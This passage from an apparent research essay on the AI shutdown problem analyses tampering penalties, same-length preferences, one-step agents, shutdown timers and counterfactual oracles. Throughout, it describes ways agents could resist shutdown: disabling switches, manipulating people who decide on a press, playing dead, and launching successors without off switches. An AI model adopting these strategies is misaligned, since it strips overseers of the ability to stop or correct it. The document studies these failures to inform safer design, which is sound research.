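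Suppose the coffee robot thinks walking to the kitchen has a one in a billion chance of involving tampering with the switch, and standing still has a one in two billion chance. Under the absolute ban, it stands still no matter how valuable the coffee is. If the ban instead required the robot to minimise the expected number of acts of tampering, the robot might tamper once now to avoid tampering several times later.

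A very large finite penalty has a milder form of the same fault. With a penalty of 10 million points, a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering lowers the robot's expected score by 0.01 points, so it fetches the coffee. A one-in-a-million chance lowers it by 10 points, which is the full value of the coffee. The designer could tell the robot to ignore any chance below 1%, but ten separate actions with a 0.9% chance each add up to nearly a 9% chance of tampering at least once.

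Defining tampering by its purpose would exclude many of these cases, because a robot that knocks the switch by accident isn't trying to stay on. But accidents can also make an agent impossible to switch off. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. A penalty for deliberate tampering wouldn't apply, because the agent didn't intend to block the button. He suggests providing several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

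### What counts as tampering

The size of the penalty doesn't matter if the agent doesn't apply it to the right actions. Thornley describes how a developer might train an agent to dislike tampering. The developer gives the agent less reward when it blocks a person's access to the button, and after enough attempts it reliably lets the person through. But the agent could also tamper in other ways, such as hiding behaviour that people would object to, arguing misleadingly against pressing the button, making threats, getting another agent to block the button, building a decoy, or making copies of itself that ignore the button.

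The developer can also train against each of these tricks. The agent may then have learned a general dislike of tampering, or it may have learned to avoid only those tricks. Thornley argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which it has learned, and that a patient agent would have reason to look for a trick the developer hasn't trained against.

His later paper gives a reason why the general dislike would be hard to learn. An agent that manipulates its user to avoid early shutdown is resisting shutdown, but one that avoids it by satisfying its user is not, even though both make a press less likely and both can be done by talking to the user. The difference depends on what people want and which kinds of influence they accept, so an agent can't apply the penalty correctly without understanding complex human preferences. If developers could reliably teach an agent those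 preferences, they would need a shutdown button less.

A commenter on the forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gave an example that is hard to classify. An AI whose goal is to make money for you persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. It may be doing its job, or it may be bribing you not to switch it off.

One reply was to check whether the AI had considered that the stipend would make a press less likely and counted this as an advantage, assuming researchers had tools good enough to read its reasoning. The commenter answered that motives can be hidden even from those who have them. A revolutionary may sincerely want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and still end up in power, because evolution gave people habits that tend to win it. Inspection would be valuable for catching an AI that schemes explicitly, but a penalty that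 relied on it would miss an AI that had only picked up habits that keep users from pressing the button.

Thorstad has a better reply, because it doesn't require anyone to list the ways an agent could tamper with the button. He doesn't dispute the other five premises, but questions whether the agent will satisfy the third. He compares the agent to his dog, which likes to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether he has given the command, and Thornley's theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down.

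He therefore adds an earlier step, at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would end badly, so an agent that wants to avoid catastrophes may prefer to shut down, even if it has no objection to tampering itself. The request also becomes part of the history, so choosing Prevent now means defying somebody. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will rank this below complying, and so it rejects the third premise without special training about buttons.

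Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't by itself show that it is hard to build agents that shut down before causing a catastrophe. Showing this would require further assumptions about how little such agents care about human preferences, and he thinks these assumptions need their own defence. An agent that fails to do everything people want may still stop before causing a catastrophe when emphatically asked to.

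This is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it is less reassuring to someone designing the agent. Thorstad accepts that an agent can be indifferent between Prevent and Press when nobody has made a request. The AI that arranged the stipend acted before anybody asked it to stop, and an AI that expects a request next week could use that week to prevent it.

A request can also increase the incentive to tamper. If it raises the chance of a press from 10% to nearly 100%, the penalty needed to satisfy the inequality becomes almost ten times as large. An agent that assigns 50 points to respecting the request would not have tampered to protect a task worth 400 before the request, but would do so afterwards. Thorstad's point about beliefs is that an agent that takes the request as a warning will expect less from carrying on, which reduces the incentive to tamper. Whether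 the agent complies depends on which effect is larger, and his argument doesn't establish that.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's alternative avoids defining tampering. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories in which they shut down after the same number of steps, and to choose at random between histories of different lengths. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it gets 1 paperclip straight away and has a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make 2. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2, so an ordinary agent resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than none if its life is short, and 3 rather than 2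 if its life is long, so it allows shutdown. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions on how it chooses, such an agent never gives up something it values merely to change how long it is likely to run.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a training method in a small grid with three coins and a button that, when pressed, extended a run from 4 steps to 8. They grouped the runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for coins when an agent had already chosen the same length too often in the series. The agent couldn't tell which run it was in, so its best policy was to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it could. They trained ten agents with these reduced rewards and ten with ordinary rewards, for 131,072 runs each. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and took the most valuable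 coin, while the agents trained with the reduced rewards pressed it about half the time. On a measure of randomness from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split), these agents scored 0.9945 and the ordinary ones 0.199. These agents collected 90.0% of the maximum coin value possible for the run lengths they chose, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary agents. In a second grid, the randomness score stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

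These agents chose between runs of known length, and half the time they chose the longer one. The experiment didn't test whether more advanced agents would make sacrifices to avoid shutdown in an uncertain world. Thornley and colleagues argue that they wouldn't, because somebody who is happy to let a coin toss decide won't pay to bias the coin. Their argument is plausible, and they plan to test it.

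Thorstad objects that the agents lose too much performance, which he calls a high safety tax. The percentages compare each agent with the best possible result for the length it chose, so they leave out whatever it missed by stopping early. Even if the coins available only in a longer run were worth a thousand times as much, a perfectly neutral agent would still pass them up half the time.

Thornley answers part of this objection by extending his rule so that the agent adds up the value it would get for each possible running time, ignoring how likely each one is. Suppose it can earn a user \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 later if it is still running. Earning \$1 now gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2 across the shorter and longer running times, and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. But if it could earn \$2 now, the totals would be 4 and 3, and it would take the \$2 even with a 99% chance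 of still running when the \$3 became available. A designer can reduce such mistakes by giving more weight to the longer running time, but has to choose the weights in advance.

Another worry is that the agent will acquire the preferences it lacks. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that causes a press in some situations and prevents one in others, so that the overall chance of a press stays the same but the agent gets better results when it stays on. People would then no longer decide when the button gets pressed. In the comments, Thornley replied that this process can create preferences where there were none but can't reverse existing ones, and that his agent already prefers allowing shutdown over giving something up to resist it.

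His own account includes a case in which the agent has no such preference. Suppose the agent takes surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips, instead of 2, in a long life after resisting. Allowing shutdown is still better if its life is short (1 paperclip rather than none), but resisting is now better if its life is long (10 rather than 3), so the rule no longer favours either option.

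A penalty for tampering can help here. Thornley notes that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would increase the number of situations in which an agent loses something by resisting. In this example, a penalty worth more than 7 paperclips would make allowing shutdown better at both lengths. In the earlier example, where resisting led to only 2 paperclips, an ordinary agent would have needed a penalty above 0.6, while Thornley's agent would have needed none.

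## What changes when the agent foresees its own future scores

A penalty lowers the agent's score for tampering but leaves in place the benefit, which comes from scores the agent expects to earn later. Scoring only actions doesn't necessarily remove this benefit either. The agent then places no value on any outcome, including the one in which it stays on, but it can still gain by tampering if it adds up its future scores. The following example shows this with invented numbers.

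### Ten steps and one button

Suppose an agent has ten steps, and each step of work scores 1. There is a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button right after the first step, and the button does nothing at any other time. After a press, work scores 0, and the agent gets a single positive score, *s*, for shutting down. The agent can work during the first step, or it can use that step to make the press either impossible or certain, which scores 0.

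| First step | Score now | Expected later scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × *s* | 5.5 + 0.5*s* |
| Prevent the press | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button | 0 | *s* | *s* |

A far-sighted agent chooses the course of action with the largest total score. If *s* is below 7, it prevents the button from being pressed. If *s* is above 11, it presses the button itself. Between 7 and 11, it works and leaves the button alone. The coffee robot behaved the same way, but its utility function gave points for coffee on a desk, while this one gives points only for working and shutting down.

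The safe range is this wide only because tampering takes up a whole step. If tampering costs the agent *c* points instead of 1, it leaves the button alone when

$$9-2c < s < 9+2c$$

If an agent can tamper in a tenth of a step and work for the rest, the safe range for *s* is 8.8 to 9.2. If tampering takes no time, the range shrinks to *s* = 9, where the agent is indifferent between all three options. This is what the agent would have earned by working for the remaining nine steps, and it is the value that utility indifference would set.

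The range also depends on how likely the agent thinks a press is. With *s* at 5 and a one-point penalty for tampering, the agent leaves the button alone if it thinks the chance of a press is below 25%, and prevents the press if it thinks the chance is higher. A designer who observed the agent only when it thought a press was unlikely would not see it tamper.

A one-step agent works in the first step whatever *s* is, because working scores 1 and its two other options score 0. If somebody then presses the button, the agent shuts down, because shutting down scores *s* and the alternative scores 0. The designer doesn't have to know how long the job will last, how likely a press is or how easily the agent could tamper.

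It would be convenient if a moderately short-sighted agent got part of this benefit. However, shortening the agent's view moves the safe range without removing the problem:

| Steps the agent counts | Prevents the press if *s* is | Presses the button if *s* is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never |
| 2 | Never | Above 3 |
| 5 | Below 2 | Above 6 |
| 10 | Below 7 | Above 11 |

Setting *s* at 9 is ideal for an agent that counts all ten steps, but with that setting an agent that counts only five will press its own button. The designer therefore has to know how far ahead the agent looks, which may be hard to find out if the agent learned to plan during training.

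Training may also determine the scores themselves. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, whose work Thorstad discusses, considered an agent in a situation it had never met in training, where one action shuts it down for good and another leads to a state it can keep returning to. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the other state means it is no longer best, provided the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. Krakovna and Kramár assumed that training is equally likely to produce either version. The more states the agent can return to, the more such swaps there are, so the share of reward functions that favour shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

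Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that current AI systems generalise from other cases much as people do. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft from other cases. This is a good reason not to treat the count as a forecast, but it does not show what these systems will have learned about shutdown, which could depend on how often requests to stop came up in training.

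### A later action is a fact about the future

Scoring only actions fails to protect the button because of how a far-sighted agent evaluates its options. In situation *h*, it gives action *a* the value

$$Q(h,a)=u(a\mid h)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\,\middle|\,h,a\right]$$

The first term is the action score, which is all that a one-step agent considers. The second is the best total the agent can expect from the next situation, *h′*. Since its present action affects which situation comes next, the agent has a reason to bring about situations where high-scoring actions will be available. In the example, being on after the first step is worth 9 to the agent, and being off is worth *s*. The agent can calculate these values from the action scores, even though the designer never assigned them.

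An agent can act now to make sure that it performs a high-scoring action later, just as it can act now to make sure that there will be coffee on the desk. For example, an agent that gets points only for working honestly would still gain by making sure that nobody stops it from working honestly next week.

Thorstad calls this way of planning backward induction and notes that some theorists, such as Binmore, reject it as a principle for making choices over time. Rejecting it wouldn't stop the agent from interfering with the button. If the agent instead picked a complete plan at the start and stuck to it, its best plan with *s* at 5 would still be to prevent the press and then work for nine steps.

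Even an agent inside the safe range can have a reason to look for other ways to prevent the press. With *s* at 8, working totals 9.5 and preventing the press totals 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. It would still score higher without a press, since nine steps of work are worth more than 8, and it would tamper if it found a way that lost it less than half a point. Soares and colleagues raise this objection to penalties for manipulation. An agent with such a penalty has a reason to search for exotic forms of influence that the penalty doesn't cover, and they think any program that runs this search is dangerous, even if its programmers expect the search to fail. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. A one-step agent wouldn't start the search unless searching itself scored well, because anything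 it found would raise only later scores.

An agent that looks ahead must also judge its later actions by some set of scores, and pressing the shutdown button changes the scores. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses a deliberately absurd example to show that an agent can go wrong whether it uses its present values or its future ones. The agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is right.

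Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, there is a 50% chance that the programmers will say "cake" and it will bake one, which it now values at 0.5. There is an equal chance that they will say "death" and it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

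This version of the problem is solved if the agent judges each later action by the values it will have at the time. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But suppose it has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while keeping quiet leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 to an agent whose values are still divided, so it keeps quiet and causes the deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, still expecting that answer, it would give something up to be able to ask.

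The agent with the button has the same problem. If it judges shutting down by the scores that apply before a press, shutting down is worth nothing, so working first totals 5.5 and preventing the press totals 9. It therefore prevents the press no matter how large the designer makes *s*. If it uses the scores that will apply after the press, it either prevents the press or causes it, unless *s* is in the safe range.

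To avoid the problem, Armstrong requires that no action change, on average, how likely the agent thinks each set of values is to be the right one. The agent can expect to learn something by asking, but not that the answer will shift its beliefs in a known direction. The condition must also hold given any further fact. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the harder one. The odds between cake and death stay even, but the agent now expects to produce one cake or death instead of three, so it would rather not hear this. The shutdown button breaks the condition because the agent's first action determines how likely its scores are to change.

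An agent can control this kind of change without using force. Armstrong points out that an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or phrase a question to get the answer it wants. An agent that wanted to keep the button from being pressed could use the same methods on the people who decide whether to press it.

### Tampering once to avoid tampering five times

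A penalty for tampering is an action score, so a far-sighted agent adds up its future penalties too. Suppose a robot gains 12 points for each of five days that its switch is disabled, and loses 10 points for each act of tampering. An engineer repairs the switch every night. If the robot disables it every morning, it scores 5 × (12 − 10) = 10 points. If it cuts the cable beyond repair on the first morning, it is penalized only once and scores 5 × 12 − 10 = 50.

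Without the penalty, both plans would be worth 60. The penalty gives the robot a reason to cut the cable, which people can't undo, because it then tampers once instead of five times. Doubling the penalty to 20 makes the daily plan worth less than zero, but cutting the cable is still worth 40.

The robot reasons this way only if it expects to tamper later. If the penalty outweighs everything it could gain by tampering, it has no future tampering of its own to prevent. Even an absolute ban doesn't guarantee this. An agent under such a ban might learn that somebody plans to alter its program so that it will disable its switch every day next week. If the ban requires it to minimize its total acts of tampering, it has a reason to tamper once today to prevent the alteration.

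Moral philosophers have debated whether someone may break a rule to keep it from being broken more often. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people try to minimise total violations of rights. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of punishing someone known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. Nozick preferred to treat rights as side-constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, points out that a side-constraint applies even when the goal is to minimise one's own breaches of it.

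Samuel Scheffler's 1985 account of rationality shows why this can seem paradoxical. He holds that if someone wants a goal achieved and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the better one. A person who wants there to be fewer murders should then apparently commit one to prevent two.

One answer is that the rule gives each person a different aim. *Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) traces this approach to a 1982 article by Amartya Sen. The approach ranks outcomes differently for each agent, so my killing an innocent person is worse relative to me than any number of killings by other people. I then have no reason to kill one person to stop someone else from killing two.

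A penalty for the robot's own tampering works in the same way, since other people's tampering doesn't lower its score. But this doesn't settle how an agent should treat its own later breaches. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, considers someone who can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five later. If her only aim is to minimise her own killings, she should kill the one. Johnson rejects this and argues that the rule must be relative to time as well as to the agent. Hammerton describes a time-relative ranking as one that can depend on when the evaluation takes place and when the thing evaluated happens.

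Portmore allows some exceptions. He thinks you may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so keeps you from breaking comparable promises on five later occasions. He also thinks you should generally refrain from murder now even if you will commit more murders later as a result, but not if refraining would lead you to commit dozens.

A designer could imitate these views by giving future penalties a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the agent would otherwise tamper *n* times later, and only the penalties are at stake, it tampers once now when

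$$n \cdot w > 1$$

An agent that foresees five later acts has this reason to tamper unless the weight *w* is 0.2 or lower. For an agent that foresees a hundred, *w* has to be 0.01 or lower. Only a weight of 0 removes the reason however many later acts the agent foresees, and an agent with that weight treats penalties as a one-step agent does.

Such an agent could still plan ahead in its work. Suppose the penalty for cutting the cable is 70, which is more than the 60 points the robot could gain, so it won't cut the cable today. It gives tomorrow's penalty no weight today, so it might spend today buying a cable cutter to use tomorrow. The next day, the penalty has its full weight again and the robot puts the job off for another day. If it foresees this, it has a reason to build a device today that will cut the cable tomorrow without further action by the robot. Building the device is also tampering,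 so the penalty should apply immediately, but this works only if the scoring method can detect what the device is for.

Philosophers also disagree about breaches whose harm hasn't happened yet. In a case from Frances Kamm (1996), a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and puts the body over it. Most people would say he may not shoot, even though he would then have killed one person instead of five. Kamm takes this as evidence against explaining the rule by the agent's relation to his own victims. Portmore replies that the bomber has already used the five as mere means, and that shooting the sixth would be a new wrong that couldn't undo the first.

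The designer faces the same choice when deciding when to apply a penalty. Suppose an agent has already rigged five shutdown buttons to fail next week, and could prevent those failures by disabling a sixth today. If the designer penalises each act when the agent performs it, the agent can't get back the points it lost for the first five, so the penalties give it no reason to touch the sixth. If the designer instead penalises the agent each time a button stops working because of the agent's actions, disabling the sixth reduces the total from five penalties to one.

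### Whether a one-step agent would stay that way

A one-step agent avoids all these calculations, but it passes up actions that only help later. Suppose it could use the first of its ten steps to sharpen its tools, scoring 0, and then score 2 points instead of 1 on each remaining step. If there were no risk of a press, this plan would total 18 points, compared with 10 for working throughout. The one-step agent would never sharpen its tools, and it would accept 1.1 points now even if it then scored nothing on the other nine steps.

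Soares and colleagues want an agent to repair safety measures that break, or at least to tell its programmers about them. A one-step agent ignores a broken off switch unless repairing or reporting it has the highest score at that moment. It also cuts the wire of a working switch if that has the highest score. But the designer can deter it with a smaller penalty than a far-sighted agent would need, because the penalty only has to exceed the immediate gain from cutting the wire.

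An agent that can rewrite its own program might stop being one-step. Soares and colleagues explain that an ordinary utility maximiser resists changes to its utility function because it expects that function to be better satisfied in future if it keeps maximising it. Stephen Omohundro called this tendency goal-content integrity. A one-step agent doesn't consider the future, so it lacks this reason to protect its goals. It will still choose to work if working scores 1 and rewriting itself scores 0. But if its job is to improve its own software, and every completed change scores 1, it has no reason to avoid a change that makes it far-sighted.

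A far-sighted agent does have a reason not to become one-step. With *s* at 5 in the original example, it expects 9 points if it stays far-sighted but only 8 if it makes itself one-step before starting, because it would then work in the first step. A one-step agent can therefore become far-sighted by accident, but would need outside help to change back. Suppose each of a thousand software changes has a 0.1% chance of making a one-step agent far-sighted, and the agent never changes back. The chance that it is far-sighted by the end is about 63%.

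Omohundro has also argued, on grounds like those of the coherence arguments, that any agent able to modify itself would turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. This argument has less force for a one-step agent, which already maximises the expected score of its current step. Such an agent can lose a lot over ten steps, as in the deal for 1.1 points, but the losses fall on later steps, to which it gives no weight, so they don't motivate it to change.

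Agents that look a few steps ahead are less stable. Suppose an agent always counts only its scores in the present step and the next one. Ordinary work scores 1 per step, but in the second step the agent can sharpen its tools instead, scoring 0 then and 3 in the third step. In the second step, it will prefer to sharpen them, because 3 is more than the 2 it would get from two steps of work. In the first step, however, it doesn't count the third step's score, so it sees sharpening as losing a point. It would give up almost a point now to stop itself from sharpening the tools later.

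The forum post *Policy Alignment* describes such conflicts as dynamic inconsistencies, in which an AI can predict that it will dislike its future self's decisions. It notes that updateless decision theory resolves them by having the agent choose its actions from the standpoint of its initial self. But this wouldn't protect the button. An initial self that counted all ten steps would still plan to prevent the press when *s* is 5. One that counted only the first step would have no preference about the rest of the plan, and therefore no conflict with its future self.

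Developers may create the strongest pressure for agents to look further ahead. If they compare an agent that looks ahead and totals 18 points with a one-step agent that totals 10, they will probably keep the first, and nothing in the one-step agent's scores would lead it to object. To keep the one-step agent and still get the other 8 points, they would have to give points for sharpening, as they would for the coffee robot's steps towards the kitchen.

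## Policies that take an action and then shut down

Rewarding an agent for sharpening tools works only if someone knows in advance that sharp tools will be useful. Another option is to have the agent score each action by all of its later results, as if the agent would never act again.

A designer can make the agent actually shut down, either after one action or at the end of a fixed period. Alternatively, the designer can let the agent keep running but have it score each action as if it were about to shut down. In both cases, the agent's plans include no actions after the real or assumed shutdown, so it gains nothing by preserving its ability to act beyond that point.

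### Agents that really stop

An oracle is an AI whose only actions are answers to questions. It could still gain power by giving an answer that tricks people into releasing it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses switching the oracle off after each answer, before anyone reads it. This removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, but also its incentive to give them a useful answer.

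They fix this by hiding a small random share of the answers from everybody. An automatic system waits to see what happens, checks the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read. It can't tell which answers will stay hidden, so it does best by always giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to manipulate people, because what happens in the world where they read the answer has no effect on the oracle's reward.

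Switching an agent off isn't enough if its utility function still counts what happens afterwards. In the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter argued that shutting a system down just tells it to maximise the current step's reward, which a designer could write into the reward function directly. Another participant couldn't see how a rule about switching the system off would produce such an agent unless the reward function also changed. This doubt seems justified. A robot that values coffee on the desk and knows it will be off in a minute will spend that minute getting something else to deliver the coffee.

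One forum proposal for a shutdown timer therefore writes the deadline into the utility function. The agent works for τ steps and earns between *r*_min and *r*_max at each. If it is still on at the deadline, it loses *D* points, which has the same effect as a reward of *D* for having shut down. The designer sets *D* at *C* times the largest difference the work could make to the agent's score, with *C* above 1:

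$$D = C\,\tau\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

If the agent has some way of shutting down for certain, its best policy satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{off at the deadline}) \ge 1-\frac{1}{C}$$

A policy that fails to shut down with probability *q* scores at most τ*r*_max − *qD*, while a policy that certainly shuts down scores at least τ*r*_min. The first can match the second only if *qD* is at most τ(*r*_max − *r*_min), which means *q* is at most 1/*C*.

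For example, suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and earns up to 1 point a minute. If it loses 1,000 points for still being on at the end, *C* is 100 and the robot shuts down with at least 99% probability. It also has no reason to slow its own clock, because its present scoring heavily penalizes running past the deadline.

The timer doesn't give anyone a way to stop the robot early, and during the ten minutes the robot has the usual reason to resist shutdown. If it could spend two minutes making sure that nobody switches it off at the start, it would still earn 8 points, so doing this is worthwhile if the chance of an early shutdown is above 20%. But the robot has nothing to gain from a scheme that takes a day. Because the deadline also limits the robot to 10 points, any penalty for tampering above 10 will stop it from protecting itself against early shutdown.

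Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use a definition of safety that such a robot could meet. They count an agent as safe if it ends up in a state it can't leave, for example by shutting down within five minutes, and they acknowledge that it might resist for a while first. They proved that if every nearly optimal policy in one environment shuts down within *N* steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, policies that are even closer to optimal shut down within *N* + 1 steps on average. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but that it can leave. The timer has the same weakness, because it works only if its test for being off can distinguish that state from real shutdown.

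Commenters on the timer proposal questioned whether an agent could ever be certain of shutting down. An agent that suspects its clock is fast has a reason to keep working in case there is time left. An agent that isn't sure it will be off has a reason to keep control of the world after it shuts down, for instance by leaving behind a machine that checks whether it is off and shuts it down if it isn't.

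The proposer replied that such insurance won't be worthwhile if the designer doesn't demand too much certainty. This is true for some settings. If the laundry robot is already 99.99% sure that it will be off, raising this to 99.999% is worth 0.09 points, or about five seconds of folding. But raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth 9 points, so the robot would give up most of the laundry for it, which makes it close to an agent whose main goal is to be shut down.

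The critic answered that an agent has nothing better to do once it finishes early, so it will use the remaining time to pursue even tiny gains in certainty. The proposer thought it might help to build an agent that settles for a good enough score and then uses as little energy as possible. Neither worked out the details, and the designer would have to set that score low enough for the agent to be sure of reaching it.

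A time-limited agent also has no reason to do work that lasts. One commenter gave the example of a skyscraper that is about to collapse in a way people can't detect. If the agent's score depends only on how things look at the deadline, this building scores as well as a sound one.

### Scoring each action as if it were the last

The other approach keeps the agent running and changes only how it scores actions:

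$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid \text{do } a,\ \text{then shut down}\,]$$

If *U* is an outcome-based utility function with no deadline, this score counts the collapse of the skyscraper however late it comes. The score leaves out anything the agent might do later. Cutting the wire of its own off switch therefore scores no better than leaving the wire alone, because an agent about to shut down has no use for extra running time. If cutting the wire uses up anything of value, it scores worse.

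A problem arises when a job takes several steps. Suppose an AI has to move a company's records to a new system. It can do this in ten small steps, each of which people can undo. The finished move is worth 10 and a partial one is worth nothing. The AI could instead launch a program that does the whole job unattended. The program has a one-in-five chance of crashing, so launching it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

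| First action | Score if the AI stops afterwards | Value if the AI carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first small step | 0 | 10 |
| Launch the program | 8 | 8 |

The rule picks the launch, although the small steps would produce a better result and give people nine chances to intervene. It would still pick the launch if the program succeeded only once in a hundred tries, because the launch's expected score would be 0.1 and the first small step scores 0. The AI's own work would score 10 at the tenth step, but the AI never reaches that step. Awarding 1 point for each completed step doesn't change the choice, since the first step then scores 1 and the launch still scores 8.

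The rule favours any action that achieves a lot at once and doesn't need the agent afterwards. Such actions tend to be hard to reverse, and the rule can lead the agent to make them harder to reverse. Suppose the agent can build a program that is worth 8 if it finishes, and there is a 25% chance that somebody will try to stop it first. With a working off switch, the program is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6, and without one it is worth 8. The agent therefore has a reason to build the program without an off switch, even though it has no reason to disable its own.

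### Successors

The program is a successor, and building it without an off switch breaks the condition that Soares and colleagues set for successors. An agent that really does shut down could also leave a successor running. One commenter on the timer proposal imagined the laundry robot building a second AI that lasts for years and seizes resources. The robot has no use for those resources after ten minutes, but it could promise them to another agent in return for help with folding now. A second AI with a ten-minute timer would be much less useful for this trade.

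Even an oracle can produce a successor, because a text answer can contain source code. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, participants discussed messages that persuade people to run a new version of the oracle, or an assistant with a narrower job, such as helping the oracle escape. One participant thought an oracle would almost never produce such a message by chance, and saw nothing in its reward that would make it search for one. Another worried about early learning, when the oracle tries answers more or less at random. People read all but a few of these answers, and the oracle gets feedback only on the few that stay hidden.

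In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) found the same problem in a design with a stop button, a time limit and a power limit. The power limit stops the agent if its expected score exceeds a ceiling. That score includes whatever a successor would achieve, so the limit may stop the agent before it finishes building one. If the successor is already running, the limit stops only the original agent. The successor is unlikely to have limits of its own, because they would lower the score that the agent built it to raise. Holtman says the general problem of stopping every successor is unsolved. In the records example, a ceiling of 5 would block the launch, but it would also block the AI's own tenth step, which scores 10.

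A designer could instead treat everything the agent launches as part of the agent, so that "then shut down" means the program stops too. The launch then scores 0, the same as the first small step, and the agent has no reason to do either. The designer also needs a test for what counts as a successor, because a scheduled email, a hired contractor and a new thermostat setting all keep having effects after the agent stops. Gunter and colleagues suggest that a definition of safe shutdown could require that the agent hasn't created any remote subagents, but they warn that this may be difficult to measure.

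### Actions that need a follow-up

The closest published relatives of this scoring rule are measures of side effects. They penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, and some of them catch delayed changes by comparing two forecasts. In one, the agent takes an action and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. In the notation of *Low impact agency* (2023), where *T* gives the next state and ∅ stands for doing nothing, the states after τ steps are

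$$T_{\varnothing}^{\,\tau-1}\big(T(s_t,a_t)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad T_{\varnothing}^{\,\tau}(s_t)$$

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) applies this to an off switch that will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. The method penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. If the method looks only one step ahead, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, because an agent that waits could still disable it at the next step. If it looks further ahead and assumes the agent does nothing more, the agent is still on after disabling the switch but off after doing nothing, so the penalty rises to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. In this case, the assumption makes tampering easier to detect.

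Assuming that the agent shuts down after each action also gives the wrong score to any action that needs a follow-up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing. *Low impact agency* mentions a self-driving car about to enter a curve, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Both works are about penalties, but the same problem affects a utility score. Steering gently into the curve and then shutting down puts the car in a ditch, so the rule favors slamming on the brakes. Lighting a stove is scored as if it causes a kitchen fire, because the score assumes the agent will never turn the stove off.

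This caution has some value, because an agent that scores actions this way prefers to leave its work in a state where somebody could switch it off at any moment without harm. People who rely on an off switch would like that, but not if it made a car brake at every bend.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* recommends forecasting with a different policy, such as the one the agent currently follows. The car would then expect to keep steering. But if a utility score used this forecast, the agent would again count what it could achieve by staying on, and so would again have a reason to protect its off switch.

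*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) raises the further objection that these comparisons give an agent no incentive to undo a delayed effect it has already set in motion. By then, both forecasts include the harm, so it doesn't change the penalty. This objection doesn't apply to *V*, which scores the outcome itself. Once the stove is lit, turning it off scores higher than leaving it on because it prevents the fire.

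The designer also has to choose how far ahead to forecast. *Low impact agency* points out that the forecast window has to be long enough to include delayed effects. Holtman describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only *N* steps ahead, and lists as an advantage that it never puts effort into anything whose benefits come later than that. With a one-hour window, the AI moving the records would gain nothing by launching a program that takes a day, but it would also ignore any damage that takes more than an hour to appear.

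### What the agent knows about its own future

An agent that scores actions by *V* will act again, and it may well know this. The shutdown after each action is therefore either an assumption that the agent uses only for scoring or a false belief.

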